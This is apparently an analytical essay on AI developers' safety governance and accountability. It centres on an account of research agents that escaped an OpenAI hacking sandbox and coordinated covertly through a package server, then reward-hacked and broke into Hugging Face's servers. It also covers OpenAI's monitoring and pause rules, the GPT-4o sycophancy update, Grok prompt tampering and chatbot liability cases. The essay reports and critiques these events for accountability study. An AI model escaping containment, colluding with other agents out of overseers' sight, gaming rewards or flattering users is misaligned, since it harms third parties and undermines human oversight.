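OpenAI did slow down a model in early August, after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company calls a critical threshold. This is good evidence that the company could still restrain itself after the reorganisation, though it would be stronger if OpenAI had named the person who made the decision.

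The many departures are harder to interpret. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reports that OpenAI also lost its chief revenue officer and its former chief operating officer in the same weeks. The company was preparing to go public, and one unnamed source described the changes as an overdue removal of poorly performing leaders. Safety staff may have left because of disagreements over safety, but we can't distinguish that from general turnover using only a list of names.

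### Next to the product or apart from it

According to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, Chen defended the merger of research and safety by saying it would give safety staff an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This is a serious argument. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed had their best experiences when teams consulted them while still working out an idea, and met the most resistance when teams came to them just before a launch. A safety engineer who sits with the product team can hear about a risky design early and help change it within days, while the product team may never read a separate department's report, even a good one.

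Critics answer that safety staff who report to a research leader have less power to delay a product. An engineer whose manager both sets the launch date and decides on her promotion has a personal reason to call a risk acceptable. Separate teams for biology and hacking may each find their own risk tolerable while nobody assesses the combined risk. Kroll and colleagues draw on past industrial disasters to recommend senior roles dedicated to safety and rewards for "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what is wrong.

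Both sides can be right, because working inside a product team helps safety engineers fix the product but makes it harder for them to refuse to release it. A company could put most of its safety engineers in product teams and keep a few people outside them with the right to stop a launch. Moving safety staff into product teams does most damage when the company also gives up that right, or leaves it with someone whose main job is to ship the product.

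Microsoft made a similar change three years before OpenAI. *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) recounts that in 2023 Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams and said it had broken up the central group and moved individual workers into product teams. At OpenAI, nobody in Preparedness appears to have lost a job. Microsoft's later safety framework delegates risk decisions to designated senior executives. A company can therefore disperse its specialists and still specify who decides, but those executives also need someone to tell them about problems.

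One person's departure can make staff elsewhere more cautious. Timnit Gebru, who worked on AI ethics at Google, lost her job in 2020 while trying to publish a paper on the harms of ever larger language models, according to *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed in other jobs and companies still mentioned her as evidence of the risk they took. This caution doesn't appear on an organisation chart, so a record of how often safety staff asked for a delay, and how often they got one, would be better evidence of whether moving them into product teams had weakened them.

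## Why did the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in not stop the work?

OpenAI has published something close to such a record for one incident. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble three times in the seven weeks before the break-in. The work continued on two of those occasions, and on the other it stopped but restarted after two days. Judging by what is public, the warnings did not stop the work for longer because each person who received them knew only part of what was happening, and apparently no rule required anyone to stop until they understood the rest.

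In the test, ExploitGym, agents must find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep agents off the internet and, in most cases, away from each other. The agents could still use Artifactory, a service on OpenAI's network that supplies software packages. During training runs in May, agents had begun leaving notes there asking for missing files. They later used it as a message board to share passwords and hacking methods. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

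Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A company has reasons to describe its own failure kindly, although OpenAI admits a good deal in both. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, point out that nearly everything the public knows comes from four sources: OpenAI's report, a talk by its researchers, a post by Hugging Face, and a study of the agents' behaviour by the outside groups METR and Redwood Research, which did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its investigation.

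### Three warnings and a restart

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did | Days until the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | Nothing that stopped the work | 46 |
| 27 June | Agents probing the network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | 14 |
| 5 July | An administrator-level takeover of Artifactory | Took Artifactory offline and repaired it | 6 |
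| 7 July | No new warning | Restarted the hacking tests | 4 |

OpenAI says "an internal team" knew in late May. It doesn't identify the team or say whether its members told anybody or had the right to stop a run. Nguyen and colleagues describe the warning signs as "ignored", which goes further than the evidence. The team may have reported what it saw and heard nothing back, or it may have taken the notes for a harmless bug. The first failure would call for a better escalation path, and the second for staff who can recognise a danger.

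On 28 May, about two days after the team's observation, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which offered a formal way to handle such a warning. But the framework refers to separate response plans for AI safety and cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI also applied the framework's risk assessments to models it had released, and only in some cases to models it used internally. The safety plan was probably broad enough to cover agents that leave each other notes on a software server. Still, an engineer who saw those notes during an internal training run might reasonably have wondered whether they were a safety problem, a security problem or just untidy research.

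On 27 June, a security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for a way in. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. At least some responders therefore knew that the agents were reaching beyond their task, but the on-call staff then advised that "stopping the evaluation run was not required". According to Nguyen and colleagues, roughly 1,200 agents used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

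The word "advised" leaves it unclear whether the on-call staff had the authority to decide if the test continued. If they did, they used it badly. If they could only give advice, somebody else decided to continue, or nobody decided and the test kept running. OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons either. One innocent explanation is that ExploitGym is supposed to make agents hack things, so the staff may have read an alert about hacking as a sign that the test was working. It's also unclear whether they knew of the May observation, or that agents had obtained administrator access to Artifactory the previous evening.

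The agents' traffic crashed Artifactory late on 4 July. The next day responders found unauthorised accounts and altered settings, and opened a security incident. They took Artifactory offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the method the agents had used to gain control, and rebuilt the service. These measures targeted the agents, so the responders evidently knew where the intrusion had come from.

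Yet OpenAI states that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Other responders had identified the board eight days earlier. This is the clearest organisational failure in the public record, because OpenAI could have avoided it without a better detector if somebody had told the incident's leaders what their colleagues already knew. The rebuild happened to wipe the board without these leaders understanding what it was.

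The restart on 7 July is harder to excuse than the advice of 27 June. Stopping in June would have meant interrupting a running test, but by 7 July the hacking tests were already off and someone had to turn them back on. OpenAI doesn't name that person or describe what they had to establish first. The agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon.

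### From the break-in to the disclosure

The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face told the local police about the attack before it knew who was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts. By then, OpenAI's staff had seen its agents reach the internet, probe a network and take over a server. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone asked on 17 July whether the agents might be the attackers.

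OpenAI discovered its link to the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. On 19 July, its monitoring detected agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems, in activity unrelated to that attack. The alert came at 12:03, and responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including some belonging to the monitoring tool. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own evidence, so it might have made the connection without OpenAI's help.

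OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, 56 days after the first observation. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July, staff found another version from the same family still running and shut it down. Nguyen and colleagues count 64 days from the first warning to that last shutdown.

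OpenAI could stop a model when staff were worried enough. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes how the company paused internal access to another model after seeing failures that its tests hadn't anticipated. It then built new tests and added monitoring before letting some staff use the model again. Employees used that model, so its failures may have been easier to notice than those of hundreds of agents in an automated test. Still, the example shows that OpenAI was probably willing to pause some work, which makes the silence about who could have paused ExploitGym more frustrating.

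### How OpenAI divided its lessons

OpenAI's report has a chapter on lessons for security and a longer one on lessons for alignment, which together take up about eight pages, but it has no chapter on lessons for the organisation. OpenAI says in the introduction that the report concentrates on technical lessons, and that it is "separately continuing to review" how it responds to alignment incidents. Its plan for improving incident response takes up just over a page near the end.

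The report ends with a table of key technical events. It gives the minute at which agents first wrote to Artifactory and first ran a command on a Hugging Face server. But it omits the team's observation in May, the advice of 27 June and the restart on 7 July, which appear only in the main text. That choice is defensible because the table is meant to be technical, but someone who reads only the table will learn very little about the decisions that let the agents continue.

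The shorter post has a similar imbalance. It quotes the agents' written reasoning at length, including one agent's "Holy shit reader is ADMIN?" on discovering how much access it had, but it quotes no employee's reasoning and doesn't mention the June alert. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is mainly worried about the models' alignment, and in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) he thinks OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic. He still complained that the technical report lacked employees' reasoning.

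Reviewing people separately from machines is reasonable, because interviews take time, employees deserve a fair hearing, and lawyers are cautious about publishing internal discussions while several authorities are investigating. But the split also let OpenAI publish a plan for fixing its organisation before publishing an explanation of what had gone wrong there.

OpenAI seems unsure how much to concede. In the technical report, it wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the post, published the same day, it used "should" instead, which comes close to admitting a mistake rather than only that a response was possible. Neither word means that a response would have worked, although The Next Web put it that way in its headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

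A few notes on a server in late May may not have stood out then as they do in hindsight. OpenAI's later review covered millions of training and test runs, and most of the cheating the company usually sees is fairly mundane, such as looking up answers on public websites. This explanation gets weaker with each warning, though, and by 5 July staff were dealing with a server that agents had taken over.

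### New rules for stopping a run

The organisational remedies that OpenAI announced in August are sensible, and they match the gaps in the timeline quite closely.

- Severity triggers will specify which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and what response each requires. Unauthorised coordination between agents is one of OpenAI's examples.
- Pausing becomes the expected response to the most serious alerts. These page responders at any hour, and if the responders can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
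- Shared ownership means that OpenAI will specify which safety, security and other teams must take part in a response.
- Decision rights will cover who can pause or end a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

The 30-minute rule is the most important change because it reverses the burden of proof. In Ali and colleagues' interviews at technology companies, whoever wanted to slow down had to justify it. On 27 June, OpenAI's test also kept running unless someone found a reason to stop it. Under the new rule, responders have half an hour to find a reason to continue. A false alarm then wastes some computing time and annoys a researcher, which is less serious than another break-in. But if false alarms are frequent, responders will be tempted to dismiss alarms quickly.

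The earlier warnings would not clearly have started the rule's 30-minute clock. OpenAI attached the rule to alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors, AI systems that examine an agent's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. The June alert came from a network security tool, and the May observation came from people. Both would depend on the severity triggers, which OpenAI intends to cover security signals and employees' reports as well.

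The term "false positive" is also ambiguous. The June alert was accurate, since agents were sweeping the network, and a strict reading of the rule, had it applied, would have required a pause. But a tired responder at a company that runs hacking tests every day might call an alert false because the real behaviour it reported seemed normal for the test. The normalisation of deviance could therefore make the rule ineffective without anyone breaking it. OpenAI could guard against this by stating in the triggers that an agent probing anything outside its assigned target is never normal.

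The authority to decide when work restarts may matter as much as the authority to stop it. A pause on 27 June would have helped only if it had lasted until someone understood the message board. Staff did interrupt the work on 5 July, for two days. Whoever approves a restart therefore needs to hear from the people who noticed earlier warnings and have enough authority to leave the test off while a research team waits.

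### What OpenAI has put in place since

OpenAI has made progress on the technical means of stopping a model. In November it announced a central system that tracks models at work across its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself fails. This would have helped in late July, when a forgotten version of the model kept running for days after the other versions had shut down, but it would have made little difference on 27 June, because nobody decided to stop.

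OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring. The chain-of-thought monitors weren't running on the tests that led to the break-in. In August, OpenAI required them for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that by 18 November the company was monitoring every internal use that involved tools.

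The organisational rules are harder to confirm from outside. In August, OpenAI described the severity triggers as still in development and wrote about ownership and decision rights in the future tense. Automatic pages and the 30-minute expectation were already in use, at least for the short term. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. If OpenAI adopts that requirement, somebody will have to justify going ahead, much as the 30-minute rule requires during an emergency. The paper's early guidelines include operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents, but OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn them into settled practice.

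OpenAI's 18 November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, treats incident response and disclosure as a separate topic alongside its safeguards for research, internal use and public release. This shows that OpenAI recognises, to some extent, that response is part of safety. A log of drills and real alerts would be better evidence if it showed how long responders took to decide, how often they paused a run, and whether anyone overruled them.

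### A model, security or organisational failure?

There is a substantial case for calling this a model failure. No employee told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were looking for answers to a test, and they kept going when they had no legitimate way to succeed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward.

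One agent wrote that hacking Hugging Face's servers was "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. A second agent hesitated over an action it had described as unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Better training could plausibly make such refusals more common, and OpenAI is now trying to teach its models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

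OpenAI's point about production safeguards also bears on the model reading, because customers don't get the bare model that took the test. When OpenAI later gave agents the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some tests. Its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions, would have flagged many of the dangerous ones. These results suggest the same behaviour is much less likely in OpenAI's products. They are poor evidence that the risk was acceptable in the laboratory, because the agents attacked a real company from there.

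OpenAI had a good reason to switch off some safeguards. It wanted to know the most that its models could do, and a filter that blocks hacking would have made a hacking test pointless. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because an alarm can alert a person without changing what the agent does or how it scores. OpenAI already had the technology, since it monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents. It counts the failure to extend its safeguards to all internal tests as one of the causes.

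OpenAI also calculates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But people had seen the message board more than six weeks before the breach, and a security tool had raised an alert two weeks before, so the new monitors would have warned OpenAI later than its existing staff and tools did. The gain would have come from two organisational measures, the page and the duty to respond to it, if they had been in place at the time.

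On the security reading, OpenAI connected agents that were good at hacking to Artifactory, a service they could hack. Many workloads shared the same credential for it, and too much depended on it staying secure. OpenAI concludes that companies need several independent barriers, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. The agents used several weaknesses that nobody had discovered before, and it's hard to blame engineers for not patching those. But after 5 July the engineers knew that agents could find such weaknesses in Artifactory. They closed the ones they knew about and kept agents connected to a rebuilt copy of the same service.

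Nguyen and colleagues make the strongest case that the failure was organisational. They reject the term "rogue" agents because people at OpenAI set the goals, loosened the restrictions and decided to continue. They prefer "AI model hazards", meaning ordinary failures of operational and technical safeguards that a company can be held responsible for. They argue that investigators who start by asking why the model misbehaved risk giving the company a defence.

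This is good advice for an investigator, but Nguyen and colleagues overstate it when they write that there is no evidence the agents could not be controlled. Engineers tried to contain the agents on 5 and 6 July, and the agents were back on the internet about a day after the restart. OpenAI could switch them off, but it hadn't shown that it could control them while they ran. Nguyen and colleagues also find it significant that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. The firings would help explain the missed warnings only if staff already feared for their jobs in May and June.

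The division of safety work between specialist teams fits this incident much better than pressure to launch a product does. The main model was never going on sale, so a launch date is an unlikely reason for keeping it running, although researchers have deadlines of their own. Alignment researchers study how agents behave and security engineers protect servers, but neither job covered agents that used a server to misbehave together. OpenAI writes that such behaviour doesn't always fit existing categories of incident, and that a response can require several specialist teams.

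The three readings also overlap, because missing the warnings probably made the model worse. OpenAI trained the research model while the message board and the unintended internet access were still available. It found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as agents sharing data, rose sharply over one of the training runs, and that training reinforced the behaviour. Stopping the work in late May might therefore have given OpenAI more time and also produced a model with less practice at unauthorised communication through a file server.

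Organisational failure is the most convincing explanation for why the warnings didn't stop the work. A badly behaved model and a weak sandbox explain why there was something to warn about, but not why the incident's leaders on 5 July hadn't heard what other responders had learned on 27 June. The kind of organisational failure is still uncertain, though documents could settle that. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August and that other states asked it to preserve internal records. Messages from 27 June might show that the on-call staff wanted to stop the test but lacked the authority. They might equally show that the staff had the authority and saw no reason to use it, in which case a clearer list of decision rights would not have helped.

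## Who answers when an AI product harms its users?

The Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test, and the victim was another company. When a product on the market does harm, more people can demand an explanation, including customers, journalists, ministers and judges. In three prominent cases from 2025 and 2026, the companies explained a good deal about what had gone wrong but did not name the person who made the decision. A fourth, older case, a dispute over a few hundred dollars, ended in a ruling on who was responsible.

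### The flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

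OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a longer account. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

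The update did well in OpenAI's usual tests before the launch. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch checks, so no test measured sycophancy.

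OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a few people's unease, and it went ahead with the launch, which it later described as "the wrong call". No rule had required it to wait, because the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. The company promised to change this.

| Part of the release process | Before the update | What OpenAI promised afterwards |
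|---|---|---|
| Problems that can block a launch | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Also deception, made-up facts, unreliability and personality |
| Tests for sycophancy | None at launch | Part of the launch checks |
| Expert testers' impressions | Outweighed by good test results | Can block a launch even if the A/B test looks good |
| Trials with users | A small A/B test | In some cases, also an early trial for volunteers |
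| Announcements | OpenAI did not announce this update in advance | Announce even subtle updates and explain known limitations |

The third change is the most important because it gives testers' impressions some weight even when nobody has turned them into a score. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, work that a company can't measure gets less effort than work that it can. OpenAI similarly gave less weight to evidence it couldn't measure. However, it didn't specify who would weigh the impressions under the new rule or how many uneasy testers would be enough. It also didn't report how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, which would show how many false alarms to expect.

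OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. It had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. So OpenAI already had a model that was better in this respect, and its failure was the decision to replace it.

It is less clear that anyone answered for the choice. OpenAI's account is unusually frank, but it uses "we" throughout, and the company decided what to explain. Users could complain or leave but could not question whoever had approved the launch, so the account was closer to transparency than to accountability in Bovens's sense.

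### The changes to Grok's instructions

xAI both develops the Grok chatbot and runs it on X, Elon Musk's social network. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's system prompt, and the chatbot began to bring up the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Two days later, as the technology site The Decoder reported, xAI called this an "unauthorized modification" that violated its internal guidelines, and said it had restored the earlier prompt. It had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources. On that occasion it blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI.

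xAI already had a review process for such changes, but whoever made the May edit got round it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. If that is accurate, xAI had a rule about who could change the prompt but had not built the rule into its software. A company can set up its systems so that a new prompt doesn't go live until a second person approves it.

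The word "unauthorized" also implies that somebody else had the authority to approve the change, but xAI named neither that person nor the one who made the edit. Blaming one employee for the edit doesn't explain why one employee could make it, and the company had reason to ask that question after February. The best evidence that the review was weak is probably that another unauthorized edit followed within three months.

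xAI promised further checks on prompt changes, a team on duty at all hours to deal with bad answers that its automated systems miss, and publication of Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The checks address the cause, provided that employees can't bypass them too. The team could shorten the next incident. Publication lets outsiders criticise the instructions, but they must trust that the published prompt is the one Grok is using, which is a small version of Brundage's Volkswagen problem.

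A better model would have helped very little here. Developers train models to follow the system prompt because otherwise nobody could build a product on them. They can teach a model to reject some outrageous instructions, but they can't easily teach it to recognise that an instruction came from an employee who had skipped a review.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, before killing herself, according to police. Six of the victims died at a school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

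OpenAI gave its version of events in a letter from its vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the attacker's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but made no referral, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". She later used a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public.

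#### Who made the decision

The dispute is over what happened between the review and the decision. About a dozen employees discussed the conversations, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The report does not name the manager who rejected their warning.

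Thirty complaints filed on 2 September go further, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR. They allege that OpenAI's investigations team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, Canada's national police, and that the global affairs team overruled it. Chris Lehane leads the global affairs team, which handles public relations and political relationships. One complaint alleges that Lehane or someone under him made the decision, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ratified it. But it makes this allegation "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove.

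Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the decision, and denied that public relations or politics played any part in it. The investigators and the legal department report to Kwon, not Lehane. Kwon doesn't say who made the decision in the remarks that Bond quotes.

British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman on 21 September, alleging that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team. *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) explains that the province bases this claim on the whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, so the lawsuit adds less evidence than it seems to. Internal messages or sworn testimony would be much better evidence.

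#### The threshold

OpenAI's threshold at the time was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The September complaints allege that the investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people". Both accounts could be true, since a threat can be credible without being imminent. The attack came eight months later, so even someone who knew in June that it was coming might have doubted that it was imminent. If so, the threshold was a large part of the problem, and a more conscientious manager who applied it strictly might have made the same decision.

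O'Leary's letter gives some support to this reading. It says that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user might not mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria. The company had begun consulting mental health, behavioural and police experts "several months" before the letter. OpenAI did not answer when Global News, a Canadian broadcaster, asked exactly when the changes took effect. The date matters because, if OpenAI relaxed the threshold before the shooting, it could have looked again at people it had already banned under the old one. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that in March the minister asked the company to recheck every message it had flagged in the past year.

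By April, OpenAI had published an escalation path in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Automated systems flag an account, and trained reviewers examine it in context. They pass more serious cases on for a deeper investigation, which assesses the risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. The company notifies the police of an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The wording of the threshold has barely changed, and the main difference is in how staff interpret it. The post doesn't identify who makes the final decision, which is what the lawsuits are about.

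With a looser threshold, OpenAI would report more people who are not planning violence. Many people describe violence to a chatbot because they are writing a novel, or are frightened or angry. If OpenAI reported 1,000 such people and one was planning an attack, the police would receive 999 useless reports and 999 people would lose some privacy. The police might also stop paying attention to the reports. OpenAI has good reason to want a threshold, but the threshold would be easier to judge if the company published how many accounts it refers to the police and how many it considers referring but does not.

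#### What a better chatbot could have done

The Next Web (2026) was right about June 2025 when it argued that "the detection worked" and that OpenAI's failure came afterwards. But the argument is too generous to OpenAI overall, because the company's system for spotting banned users missed the second account.

What ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar is also in dispute. *Mother Jones* magazine reported that it had advised her on avoiding OpenAI's moderation and on making a 3D-printed gun. OpenAI replies that the plaintiffs quote the conversations selectively, and that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. Those figures don't rule out dangerous advice on other occasions, and they are hard to interpret without knowing how many requests ChatGPT answered. If the magazine's report is accurate, better training could have prevented that advice.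 But a refusal goes only to the user, so it would not have alerted anybody in Tumbler Ridge.

#### Before the court

OpenAI has had to explain itself more in this case than in the previous two. Canadian ministers summoned its representatives to Ottawa, and in April Altman told the town in an open letter that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities (Fortune, 2026). The apology doesn't settle legal liability, and OpenAI is contesting the lawsuits on two grounds.

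OpenAI first argued that the victims' cases belong in British Columbia, because they concern local policing, mental health treatment, firearms rules and schools, and the witnesses are there. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) described dozens of such motions in September. OpenAI also argued, in a motion that became public on 7 December, that it had no legal duty to warn the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company denied having the "special duty" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person.

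The comparison with a therapist partly helps OpenAI, because a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge threats, whereas a chatbot company has hundreds of millions of users it has never met. But by the time OpenAI made this decision, an automated system had already flagged one account and people had read it. The court will have to decide whether that is enough to create a duty, and JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) describes current law as uncertain on this point.

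On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep all the quoted conversations secret, but allowed the parties to black out instructions for making weapons and references to third parties. Bot Mutiny notes that neither the Canadian police nor any other public body in British Columbia had asked for secrecy, and that the province opposed it. The ruling will let outsiders check some of what both sides say about ChatGPT. Nobody has yet ruled on whether OpenAI was negligent, or on the province's claim, reported in *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026), that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That claim depends partly on what the police would have done with the call.

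### Air Canada's chatbot

A tribunal did reach a decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. It also linked to a page that correctly stated that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt flew and then claimed the discount, but the airline refused. He sent it a screenshot, and an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The employee promised to pass the problem on so that the airline could update the chatbot, but Air Canada still didn't pay.

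Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims online. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case in February 2024, said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

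The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to establish five things:

- Air Canada owed him a duty of care, which it did because he was its customer.
- The statement was untrue or misleading.
- The airline had been negligent, meaning that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
- He had reasonably relied on the statement. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another.
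- He had lost money as a result.

The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Its decisions do not bind other courts. The chatbot was probably much simpler than today's, since the conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT's release. But the tribunal's reasoning did not depend on how the chatbot worked, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was.

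### How developer and deployer share responsibility

Under the ruling, customers can start by holding the company they dealt with responsible for what its chatbot tells them. Moffatt didn't need to find out who had built the software or why it was wrong. The deployer is also well placed to prevent such mistakes, because it knows its own refund rules and can test the chatbot against them.

The developer's share of responsibility is harder to determine. In the earlier gas heater chatbot example, the heater company would, by the same reasoning, answer to the customer. It might then try to recover the money from the laboratory that trained the model. Its chances would depend largely on their contract, which the laboratory probably wrote. The laboratory could argue that the heater company chose to use a general-purpose model for advice about gas, and the heater company could reply that it had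 no way to inspect or retrain the model.

Some of the engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed believed that final responsibility lay with the client who deployed their work. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal found the deployer, Air Canada, responsible. That does not settle whether the engineers were right, because Air Canada was the only company before the tribunal, which had no reason to consider whether a supplier was responsible too.

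The company that compensates harmed users may not be the one that can repair the model, so the same fault can keep harming other deployers' customers. A developer may also change a model after a deployer has tested it. The deployer then answers for behaviour it has never seen, unless its contract requires the developer to give notice of changes and the deployer repeats its tests.

*Moffatt* also did not decide what a company owes people who never used its product, which is at issue in the lawsuits by those shot at Tumbler Ridge. Air Canada's duty came from its commercial relationship with Moffatt, and most of the Tumbler Ridge victims presumably had no such relationship with OpenAI that bears on the case. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, as xAI does Grok, so there is at least no argument about which company is responsible. People inside such a company can still argue about which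 team was responsible, as the dispute over Lehane shows.

Small or scattered harms are the least likely to reach any forum. Moffatt waited about 15 months for C$812, and many customers would have given up. Someone whom ChatGPT's flattery encouraged to make a rash decision in April 2025 would find it even harder to prove how much harm the flattery had done. Larger harms are reaching the courts. Before the September complaints, people had filed more than 30 lawsuits against OpenAI and other AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbot users, according to NPR's count (Bond).

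### Which failures would a better model have prevented?

Each case contains more than one failure, and they call for different repairs.

| Failure | Would a better model have prevented it? | What else might have? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT flattered its users | Yes | A launch test for sycophancy |
| OpenAI launched the update despite testers' unease | No | A rule that lets their concerns block a launch |
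| Someone changed Grok's instructions without approval | No | A lock that requires a second person's approval |
| ChatGPT helped Van Rootselaar, if the reports are accurate | Yes | Filters on its answers |
| OpenAI did not tell the police about her | No | A lower threshold, or possibly a different decision-maker |
| She used a second account | No | Better detection of banned users |
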